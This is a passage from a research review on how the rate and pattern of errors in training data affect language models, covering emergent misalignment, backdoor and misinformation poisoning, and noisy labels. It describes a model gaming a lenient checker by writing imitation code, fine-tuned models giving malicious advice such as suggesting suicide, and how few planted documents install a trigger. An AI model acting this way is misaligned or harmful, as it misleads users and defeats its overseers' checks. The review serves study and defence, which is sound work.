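| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. Size had no clear effect among these models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because a less capable model will give more false answers even if its tendency to do harm hasn't changed.

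Qwen3.8's near-zero result may have a technical cause. Domingues and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. In 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, these additions didn't reach the part that combines information from different words. Training all the parameters would show whether the model is resistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code made a slightly older relative, Qwen3.5-397B, less aligned, as it did GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B.

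Gemma 4 also has a large shift in deception, 0.425, despite its low average. The models already gave many deceptive answers before training, which left less room for an increase, so a modest rise counts as a large shift. The eight standard questions can miss such changes. Insecure code averaged 0% on those questions across all eight models, even though discrimination shifted by 0.18.

These tests of newer models used training sets that contained only bad examples, so they don't provide new thresholds for mixtures of good and bad examples. Domingues and colleagues also removed any test item from the same field as the training data. Removing those items is the right way to measure how far misbehavior spreads, but it would miss most of the conditional misalignment that Dubiński's team found.

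## Does it matter whether errors are scattered or repeated?

Errors that are consistent with one another usually do more damage than the same number of unrelated ones, so two corpora with the same error rate can affect a model quite differently. The error rates and wrong shares given so far are averages over a whole collection, and they can hide a topic on which most answers are wrong in the same way.

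### When the right answer is still the most common

During training, a model learns roughly how often each answer follows a question. Suppose that a share e of the answers to one question is wrong, and that the errors fall evenly on m different wrong answers. The right answer then has a share of 1 − e, and each wrong one has e/m. The right answer stays the most common as long as

1 − e > e/m, which is the same as e < m/(m + 1).

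With four wrong answers, this holds until 80% of the answers are wrong. With one repeated wrong answer, it fails at 50%.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for programs that sort items into K categories. Certain neural networks can still learn the best possible sorting rule if random mislabeling affects less than (K − 1)/K of the examples, which is 80% for five categories. The proof assumes a practically unlimited supply of examples and errors spread evenly across the wrong categories.

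The number of possible wrong answers to a question limits how much errors can scatter. Errors on a yes-or-no question all agree because it has only one wrong answer, while errors about a drug's dose can differ because many wrong doses are possible.

Whether the most common answer wins also depends on the temperature setting. *Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people whose work the model learned from. At temperature T, the model raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If 60% of the training answers are wrong and the model has learned the shares exactly, its chance of answering correctly is:

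| Wrong answers in training | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over four alternatives | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| All the same | 40% | 31% | 0% |

At lower temperatures, scattered errors lose their influence and a repeated majority error gains it.

### One bad topic in a good corpus

A fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples might include 100 on one topic. If 70 of those 100 give the same wrong answer, they add only 1.2 percentage points to the error rate of the whole set (70 ÷ 6,000). But they outnumber the 30 right answers, so a model trained on the set will probably learn the wrong one. If the 70 errors were spread evenly over four wrong answers, each would appear 17 or 18 times, and the right answer would still be the most common.

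An audit could easily miss this problem. A random sample of 400 examples would contain about seven on this topic, and perhaps five of those would be wrong. The auditor would report an error rate of about 1% and might not notice that the errors were about the same thing.

Scattered errors can also outnumber correct answers on rare topics by chance. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, errors fall independently, and each question has one plausible wrong answer. A question with one training example has a 20% chance of having only a wrong answer. With five examples, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 6%, and with 101 examples a wrong majority is practically impossible. Models are weaker on rare facts anyway. In tests of the open model OLMo, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency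 in the training text and the chance that the model recalled it correctly.

### Experiments with random and consistent errors

The early evidence came from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. The best network still identified more than 90% of digits. Some random labels were correct by chance, so of every 101 labels, about 11 named the correct digit and 10 named each of the others, and this small lead was enough for the network to learn from.

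They then made one wrong digit more common than the rest. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit was almost as common as the right one, which is consistent with the calculation above. But the networks needed more data as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A small fine-tuning set may therefore tolerate much less noise than the formula implies.

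Later work on text was less reassuring. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) describes earlier findings that BERT, a language model from 2018, withstands random mislabeling without special treatment. But when the errors depended on the text's content, none of the standard remedies improved its best performance. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites the same research as showing that these more realistic errors cause substantial losses.

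Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and consistent errors directly. They trained Laya, a model that picks one of several listed options, on 2,818 synthetic examples, such as customer messages that it had to send to the right department. With correct labels it scored 86.9%. These are the losses after they replaced some of the labels:

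| Labels replaced | Replacement | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random wrong option | 0.2 |
| 20% | Random wrong option | 3.4 |
| 40% | Random wrong option | 8.7 |
| 20% | Always the same rival for each option | 7.4 |

Consistent errors in 20% of the labels did nearly as much damage as random errors in 40%. A repeated error can do harm well before it outnumbers the correct label, because the model has to apply what it learned to new messages, and a few misleading examples can change its answer on some close calls. The simple calculation would have predicted no loss, since the correct label was still about four times as common as the wrong one.

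Each figure comes from a single training run. The rivals were also the options that Laya was already worst at distinguishing from the right ones, so some of the extra damage may come from their plausibility rather than from repetition. Khan and Misri chose the rivals using the test questions, which could exaggerate the difference further.

Similar models behave the same way when the wrong examples are in the prompt and there is no training. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) found that giving all the mislabeled examples the same wrong label lowered the score of a model called Jev by 13.2 points more than spreading them over several labels did.

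#### Competing solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and all the wrong ones that the method could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

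A model of 86 million parameters trained with random errors scored 59.0%, so it favored the correct solutions slightly more than their frequency warranted. A model of the same size trained on the false rule scored 48.8%, which is no preference. The contrast also appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When the 86-million-parameter models solved problems themselves, the one trained with random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on the false rule got 35.5%.

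When the errors were consistent, the model preferred whichever rule was more common in the examples. It chose the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the examples followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for each correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by matching the proportions in the examples.

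The correct solution's advantage over random errors is smaller than it first appeared. An earlier version of the work compared the correct solution with just one wrong one, and the model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time. But the correct solution can win that comparison simply because the errors split the remaining probability, and Krestnikov withdrew several conclusions that had relied on it. Models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth on this dataset. One false rule of a different design did lose slightly to the correct answer, so consistency doesn't guarantee that a model will rate an error as likely as the truth.

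In a further test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and the models did not prefer the original paragraphs to the altered ones.

#### Errors in grading

The pattern of errors also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and a checking program rewards the good ones. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that moderate random grading errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected.

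Consistently rewarding wrong answers was far worse than scattered errors. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate did not predict the damage, since one pattern of false rewards ruined the model while another with a higher rate only stopped it from improving.

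### What a small amount of planted text can do

Researchers who study data poisoning have changed models' behavior with far smaller shares of bad text than any of these experiments used. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study of pretraining, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a fixed number of documents in each training set that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase.

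At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave it no protection. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. In fine-tuning experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the number of planted examples also mattered far more than whether the set held 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

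These results fit the earlier calculation if the share of wrong text is measured over passages containing the trigger phrase. The phrase presumably appeared almost nowhere outside the planted text, so planted text made up close to 100% of those passages, even though it was a minute share of the whole corpus.

#### False claims without a trigger

Planted text can also change a model's answers to ordinary questions. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that such text shifted which of two products or factual claims a model favored, for any user who asked about them.

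The best-known medical example is a study by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they planted medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a training set. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. Here too, the share of false text within the topic matters more than its share of the whole corpus. If a medical subject takes up 0.01% of a corpus, and false text on that subject takes up 0.001%, then a tenth of the text on that subject is false.

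In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used false claims that real people had posted. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu further trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, 1.76% of the total. For comparison, they trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

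They then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The count for the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers per run. The models repeated the story more reliably than the statistic. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183, and others gave numbers such as 13 or 133, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

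Removing the false text from later training did not correct the models' answers. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then trained them further on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 in 165 tests. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers. But in one version of the experiment, the corrected models made only 10.8% of choices correctly in a game that relied on knowing the capitals, compared with 88.4% for models that had never learned the false ones. Other versions showed much smaller losses.

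Adding clean examples can strengthen a planted trait. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept 600 poisoned examples fixed and varied the number of clean ones. With up to 1,000 clean examples, two models showed the planted persona in at most 8.3% of tests with a particular name. With 20,000 clean examples, which cut the poisoned share to about 3%, the rates rose to 71.9% and 77.3%, though those runs were also longer. In a related comparison, the effect depended on clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and general instruction data almost never produced it.

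### Which ordinary errors repeat?

Mistakes with a common cause tend to agree. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) discusses numbers that AI developers collect from scientific papers. A single misread digit usually stands out because correct values from other papers outnumber it. But if every paper in a group uses a unit that the collecting program misreads, or if later authors copy a wrong value from an earlier paper, wrong values can become the majority.

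The corpora described earlier have several likely sources of repeated errors:

- **Copied code.** Insecure Stack Overflow snippets had more copies than secure ones, and 70% of the sampled answers on SSL/TLS were insecure, often because they turned off the same safety check.
- **Superseded rules.** Every tax page written in the same year gives the same old amount, so these errors agree perfectly even if no author copied another. The right answer may be rare in a corpus collected soon after a change.
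- **Official simplifications.** Commercial tax sites and volunteer training can repeat a misleading sentence from one IRS publication.
- **Popular health myths.** *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that models can reproduce familiar arguments against vaccines and for alternative cancer treatments.
- **Common omissions.** Authors can get a side effect wrong in many ways, but they can leave it out in only one.

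Typing mistakes, misremembered doses and bugs found in only one program are more likely to be scattered. Many real errors are partly scattered and partly repeated. For example, two forum users may give different wrong deadlines for returning a tenant's deposit because they live in different states, while hundreds of others repeat the deadline from the largest state.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models fresh from pretraining can repeat false statements from their training text, and that further training makes them repeat some of these less often, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers know to look for these errors but are less likely to notice an outdated tax credit or a missing drug warning.

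### Where the comparison with planted text fails

Souly and colleagues got the figure of 250 documents by teaching models a new response to a phrase with no established meaning. That is probably much easier than replacing a fact that thousands of other pages state correctly, so the figure is not a threshold for ordinary errors. Ordinary questions have no unique trigger, so correct answers compete with the wrong ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behavior, but did not test whether it would survive the full training that a commercial model receives.

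An attacker can also make every document support the same false claim. People who repeat a mistake vary the wording, add exceptions and argue with one another, and some pages quote the claim only to refute it. This variety could weaken the error's effect on the model, or it could help the model learn the error by presenting it in many contexts. The bushfire experiment suggests that real posts can be consistent enough to affect a model, but it covers only one story.

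Text planted in public comment sections must survive web crawling and filtering before it can influence a model, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. An error that an auditor finds in a finished training set has already survived both.

Ordinary errors can also be far more numerous than planted ones. A popular myth or an old tax figure may appear on thousands of pages, so if a model doesn't learn it, too little repetition is unlikely to be the reason. The number of correct answers to the same question in the corpus matters more. An audit could measure this by grouping answers by question and counting the questions where the most common answer is wrong.

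## Do ordinary human mistakes affect models as manufactured ones do?

Models trained on ordinary human mistakes repeat them in the field they were trained on, but researchers have not shown that such mistakes make a model misbehave elsewhere. Most of the evidence about thresholds comes from wrong answers that a language model was told to write. Human errors differ from these in wording, severity and the writer's apparent aims, and any of these differences could change the effect of training.

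### Models copy faults in human code

*Quality In, Quality Out* reports that cleaning a code dataset hardly changed a model's test scores but made the code it wrote much less faulty. The researchers ran the static analyzer Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, and it flagged 4.98%. They fine-tuned one copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on all the functions and another on the set without flagged functions or those with broken syntax. Each copy then wrote 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's.

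A natural fault rate of about 5% therefore more than doubled the share of flagged code. Many of the faults were minor, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. About 1% of the training functions had security problems. Removing the flagged functions cut the number of security problems in the generated code from about 5,000 to 2,800, which was a smaller proportional drop than for faults in general.

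These results probably overstate the benefit of cleaning, because the researchers used the same analyzer, Semgrep, to clean the data and to grade the output. Faults that Semgrep can't detect remained in both training sets. The researchers also tested the models only on code.

### The main test on unrelated questions

Wang and colleagues tested whether human mistakes cause broader misbehavior in an appendix to their study of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on three flawed collections of human writing and on a sound counterpart of each:

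| Material | Flawed examples | What was wrong with them | Sound examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from public code repositories | 6,000 | Security holes; GPT-4o rated these the most insecure | 6,000 |
| Mathematics answers | 5,039 | Low quality | 3,516 |
| General questions and answers | 1,876 | Missing context, or content that broke OpenAI's policy | 6,000 |

The functions came without questions, so GPT-4o wrote a request for each one. The team also trained models on four other collections of ordinary human code and mathematics.

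Some of the resulting models gave many misaligned answers, but they were also often incoherent, and the two problems grew together during training. The team excluded models that were incoherent in more than 5% of their answers, or 15% by a looser definition. Among the remaining models, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

The mistakes themselves don't seem to have caused much of the misalignment in the incoherent models either. Flawed data produced only slightly more misalignment than sound data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature, which was active in all the models misaligned by synthetic data, was barely active in the incoherent models.

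In the most direct comparison, from the same study, wrong mathematics answers written by GPT-4o caused emergent misalignment, while poor answers written by people did not cause it in any model that stayed coherent.

The misaligned answers were also milder. A model trained on ordinary Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. When a user asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance." Another answer correctly warned against putting water on burning oil but recommended flour, which can catch fire. The grader counted both as misaligned, though the first reads like a crude joke and the second like careless advice.

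### Why human writing can make a model incoherent

Wang and colleagues suspect that the incoherence comes from training a model on text it would be unlikely to write itself. When the model gives a token probability p, the loss is −log p, and the training signal that raises the token's score is proportional to 1 − p. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 and the signal is 0.1. At 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 and the signal is 0.99, almost ten times as strong.

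Human answers contain many such improbable tokens, including unusual phrasing, abbreviations and abrupt changes of subject, so training on them can change a model a great deal even when every answer is correct. The team connects this to earlier research in which models trained by reinforcement learning did poorly after fine-tuning on text from another source. On this account, the model starts to produce garbled and provocative replies, a few of which are coherent and nasty enough for the grader to classify them as misaligned.

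To test the idea, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite the answers in four of the datasets as little as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice, yet models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. This supports the explanation, since the subject matter stayed the same and mainly the wording changed. But GPT-4o may also have corrected some mistakes in the flawed answers, which could itself have reduced misalignment.

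### What the test leaves open

The general question-and-answer set provides little evidence about the effect of wrong answers. The team describes it as naturally incorrect, but selected items for faults other than a poor answer, such as a reference to a graph the model couldn't see. The remaining evidence comes from insecure code and poor mathematics. None of the flawed sets consisted of mistaken health, legal or tax advice, where a similar result would be most useful.

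Training was also very short. Incoherence appeared after five to ten steps, and the reported comparisons come from steps 5 to 15. Even with 64 examples in each step, 15 steps would cover only 960 examples. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 had processed about 1,000 insecure examples before it showed any significant misalignment. For some of the coherent models in Wang's test, training may have ended before emergent misalignment could develop. Longer training alone would not solve the problem, because incoherence would hide the result. Rewriting the answers while checking that each mistake survived would allow a longer test.

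A version of GPT-4o without safety training did worse. Even before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers were misaligned, and about half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Training on harmless human data, or on synthetic examples of cheating at programming tests, raised that rate as much as threefold, and the answers stayed coherent. But the increase occurred only on the few subjects where the model already gave misaligned answers, whereas training on synthetic bad advice produced them on many.

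Wang and colleagues do not rule out that human data could cause true emergent misalignment. They consider this more likely when the data is clearly malicious or the model has not had reinforcement learning before fine-tuning. Models specialized straight after pretraining meet the second condition.

### Other experiments with human writing

The closest later test gave a similar result. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that, when strengthened, made open models misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. Many of the top documents were about villains, manipulation or domination.

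They fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 of these documents, each paired with a suitable prompt, after GPT-4o-mini had removed web clutter but kept the content and tone. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. These are the results for 1,000 examples at the same learning rate:

| Model | Human documents: misaligned | Human documents: incoherent | Model-written answers: misaligned | Model-written answers: incoherent |
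|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3% | 73.3% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.6% | 32.1% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Each percentage comes from 240 answers, so 4.6% is 11 of them. Still, the model-written answers caused more misalignment and much less incoherence in both models. Their subject matter contributed to the effect, since answers based on random documents misaligned Gemma 3 only 4.0% of the time.

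Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or from the way models phrase things. Li and colleagues also found that the format of training data matters. The cause is important for real corpora because Stack Overflow posts and online consultations are questions and answers written by people. Mistakes in them could cause emergent misalignment if the format is responsible, but probably won't if model phrasing is necessary. The web documents can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers chose them for their sinister themes, not for factual errors. As of August 2026, Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which fine-tuning on human data had caused emergent misalignment.

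#### Social media posts

Low-quality human text can do damage in continued pretraining too. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained four models on real posts from Twitter, now X, and varied the proportion of junk. They defined junk in two ways. One definition covered posts that were short and very popular. The other covered posts that GPT-4o-mini classified as shallow or attention-seeking, including conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims. Afterwards they gave every model the same brief training in following instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on difficult science questions, where higher is better, and on harmful requests, where higher means more risk:

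| Junk definition and test | Untouched | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular: science | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Short and popular: risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Shallow: science | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Shallow: risk | 61.4 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 |

Junk defined by its content is closer to factual error, and it did little harm to science scores until it made up the whole set. Risk rose by 22 points even when none of the posts were junk, and by about the same amount when all of them were. Most of that increase must therefore come from training on posts of any kind or from the instruction training that followed. Popular posts had a clearer effect, but popularity doesn't measure accuracy. Neither kind of junk can serve as a proxy for mistaken medical or legal advice.

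#### Benign data that looks harmful

Ordinary specialist data can slightly weaken a model's safeguards without making it malicious. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on small legal, cybersecurity and engineering datasets. Attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers then succeeded 20.0% to 21.7% of the time, up from 18.8%. Results on tests for traits such as toxicity and dishonesty changed little.

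Automatic grading can also exaggerate the harm. In the blog post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several real, benign datasets, and the usual scoring method then classed the model as misaligned. They checked the answers by hand and discounted those that had drifted into fiction or merely gave mediocre advice. They concluded that only "trace amounts" of emergent misalignment remained, on certain types of question.

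Many forum users swear, so a model trained on their posts could also receive a worse alignment score because of its tone. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that models asked to judge only the content of an answer still marked it down for swearing. The post also reports that training on profanity made a model less polite in mostly harmless ways.

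### Does apparent intent matter?

A wrong answer may do more damage in training if its writer seems to intend harm. The main evidence is a control experiment by Betley's team, in which models seemed aligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching or another legitimate purpose. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Betley's team proposed that such data has an innocent explanation, so a model can fit it without learning malicious intentions.

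Most human mistakes have an innocent explanation too. A programmer who posts code that accepts every security certificate is usually trying to get someone's program to connect. If Betley's team is right, training on such answers should make a model careless or poorly informed, and should be less likely to make it malicious.

But an innocent explanation doesn't always prevent misalignment. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions as classroom material, even though the added wording specified that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. In one example, it replied to a question about gender roles that women belong in the kitchen. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompts, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o hardly ever gave misaligned answers after the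 same training as the misaligned GPT-4.1, which suggests that the protection depends on the model.

Subtle errors are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. The subtly wrong health answers in Wang's experiments sounded helpful, yet they caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. This may be because they also sounded expert. A writer who can explain how a sauna affects blood pressure should know that aspirin makes bleeding worse, so the bad advice looks more like malice, whereas the same advice in a rambling forum post looks more like ignorance. Researchers could test this by training models on the same mistakes in expert and amateur wording.

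Human wording might also make hidden misalignment worse. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on false trivia answers whose style ranged from close to the model's own to very different. Conditional misalignment increased as the answers became less like what the model would have written. Language models wrote all of these answers, and human answers may differ even more from a model's own style.

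Neither Wang's nor Vetter's team reports testing its human-data models with prompts that resemble the training examples. Misalignment below 1% on ordinary questions therefore doesn't rule out conditional misalignment. A simple check would be to ask a model trained on the 6,000 vulnerable functions to answer the same questions in a code-like format.

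## How do measured error rates compare with the levels that cause harm?

Measured error rates for general code are lower than the shares of wrong data that clearly damaged models or made them misbehave on ordinary questions. Rates for Java security answers and health pages are much higher, and whether they reach a harmful level depends on the unit used to count errors and on how serious the errors are. Legal and tax text has no measured rate to compare.

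### Levels at which models changed

In tests of open-ended advice, bad answers were rare until about half the training examples were wrong. On some tests with short, fixed answers, scores began to fall sharply when between 30% and 50% of the examples were wrong. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions when 25% of the training data contained subtle health errors, and when 75% of it was insecure code. When the questions resembled the training data, Dubiński and colleagues saw some misalignment with only 5% insecure code.

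Ouyang and colleagues also asked their models questions unrelated to the training field, and the results point to higher thresholds. When half the finance examples were wrong, the judge rated none of the models' answers evil. At 75% wrong, it rated 5.0% of answers evil for subtle errors and 9.5% for obvious ones, and at 90%, 38.9% and 22.5%. Models trained on insecure code gave no evil answers even at 90%. Testing at temperature 0 may have hidden some misbehavior. The paper prints the finance results twice, apparently once where the health results belong, so readers can't use it to check the 25% figure for health.

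Lowering the share of wrong data doesn't always make a model safer. Dubiński and colleagues found that average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and chance didn't explain the drop.

### Measured rates beside the closest experiments

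In the table below, bad answers are those that Ouyang's judge rated poor or dangerous.

| Material | Kind of error | Measured rate | Closest experiment | Fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java security answers, Chen and colleagues | Insecure code | 45% of answers | Wang and colleagues: mild misalignment at 75% insecure code | Partly |
| C and C++ snippets, Jallow and Bugiel | Analyzer warnings | 3.2% of snippets, or 7.8% of those the analyzer could read | Dubiński and colleagues: misalignment on code-like prompts at 5% insecure code | Partly |
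| Java posts checked with ExampleCheck | Possible misuse of commands | 31% of posts | Ouyang and colleagues: 5% bad answers at 25% wrong code | Partly |
| GitHub code, Jahanshahi and Mockus | Faults that someone later fixed | 3.0% of file versions | *Quality In, Quality Out*: 5% flagged functions more than doubled the faults in a model's code | Partly |
| JavaScript snippets | Mostly style | All snippets | None | No |
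| Obsolete Stack Overflow answers | Outdated advice | At least 0.2% of answers | None | No |
| COVID-19 sites, Stern and colleagues | Inaccurate statements | 28% to 58% of sites in four reports, under 10% in two | Wang and colleagues: misalignment at 25% subtly wrong health answers | After conversion |
| Weight-loss sites, Fappa and Micheli | Unsubstantiated claims | 54% and 94% of sites | Same as for COVID-19 | After conversion |
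| Adenoid sites, Jiang and colleagues | More than half the information inaccurate | 11% to 15% of sites | None | No |
| Online diagnoses in China | Wrong diagnosis | 8% on a private platform, 25% on public ones | Ouyang and colleagues: no bad answers at 25% wrong health answers | Partly |
| IRS helpline | Wrong answers by telephone | 4% to 10% of answers | Ouyang and colleagues: at most 1% bad answers at 10% wrong legal answers | No |
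| Legal and tax text | Not measured | Not measured | Ouyang and colleagues: 10% to 41% bad answers at 75% wrong | No |

The online diagnoses match the experiments best, because a patient's question with a doctor's reply already has the form of a fine-tuning example. The 25% rate on the public platforms equals the level at which Wang's team saw misalignment. But an honest misdiagnosis of hives is probably milder than the errors in that experiment, which were deliberately generated with a language model.

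This difference affects every row, since Vetter and colleagues found that human writing caused less misalignment than model-written examples. A measured rate above an experimental threshold is therefore a reason to test a model trained on that material, but it doesn't prove that the model will misbehave.

The rows with no fair comparison lack one for different reasons. Missing semicolons are not wrong answers, and the count of obsolete answers includes only those that someone complained about. Jiang and colleagues graded each site's accuracy from 0 to 5 and used the grade to weight another score, but their count of mostly inaccurate sites doesn't show how many statements were wrong on the other sites. The IRS figures describe speech, not text that a developer could collect.

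### From sites to claims

The COVID-19 reports count a site as inaccurate if it has at least one inaccurate statement. The page-to-claim formula, 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), converts this into a share of wrong claims. If 28% of sites are inaccurate and each has 40 claims, the result is 1 − 0.72^(1/40) ≈ 0.8%. Other values of n give quite different results:

| Claims per site | If 28% of sites are inaccurate | If 58% of sites are inaccurate |
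|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The calculation assumes that all sites have the same number of claims, that each claim is equally likely to be wrong regardless of the others, and that the assessors caught every error. The second assumption is doubtful because, in a study of pregnancy advice that Fappa and Micheli reviewed, 16% of pages were entirely inaccurate even though the overall accuracy score was 83%. If 17% of claims were wrong independently and each page had only three claims, about 0.5% of pages (0.17³) would be entirely inaccurate.

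For a given share of inaccurate sites, the claim error rate is higher when errors cluster on the same sites. The figures in the table are therefore closer to minimums than to best estimates.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A detector misses some faults and raises some false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate combines the faults it catches with its false alarms:

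flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a detector flags 10% of a corpus and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is

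(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9%.

In 1,000 items, 59 would be faulty. The detector would catch 53 of these and also flag 47 sound items, so almost half its flags would be false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade answers. The researcher estimates the model's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample whose correct labels are known. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming that it was equally accurate on all of them.

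Small calibration sets make low error rates hard to estimate. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. If a judge with this record flagged 5% of a corpus, the formula would estimate the true error rate at about 2%, but every flag could still be a false alarm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the sum of sensitivity and specificity is only slightly above 1, the value for random guessing.

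The calibration set must also represent the corpus. In the sample that Jallow and Bugiel inspected to test the insecure-code detector DICOS, it had flagged 194 of 223 insecure posts (87%) and left 567 of 2,161 secure posts unflagged (26%). With the overall flagged rate of 2.9%, the formula gives

(0.029 + 0.262 − 1) / (0.870 + 0.262 − 1) ≈ −5.4,

or a true rate of about −540%. The result is impossible because three quarters of the inspected posts were ones that DICOS had flagged, compared with 2.9% of all posts. This made its specificity look far too low and its sensitivity probably far too high.

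If a study reports only the precision of its flags, a different calculation works:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / sensitivity.

Without an estimate of sensitivity, flagged rate × precision gives a minimum.

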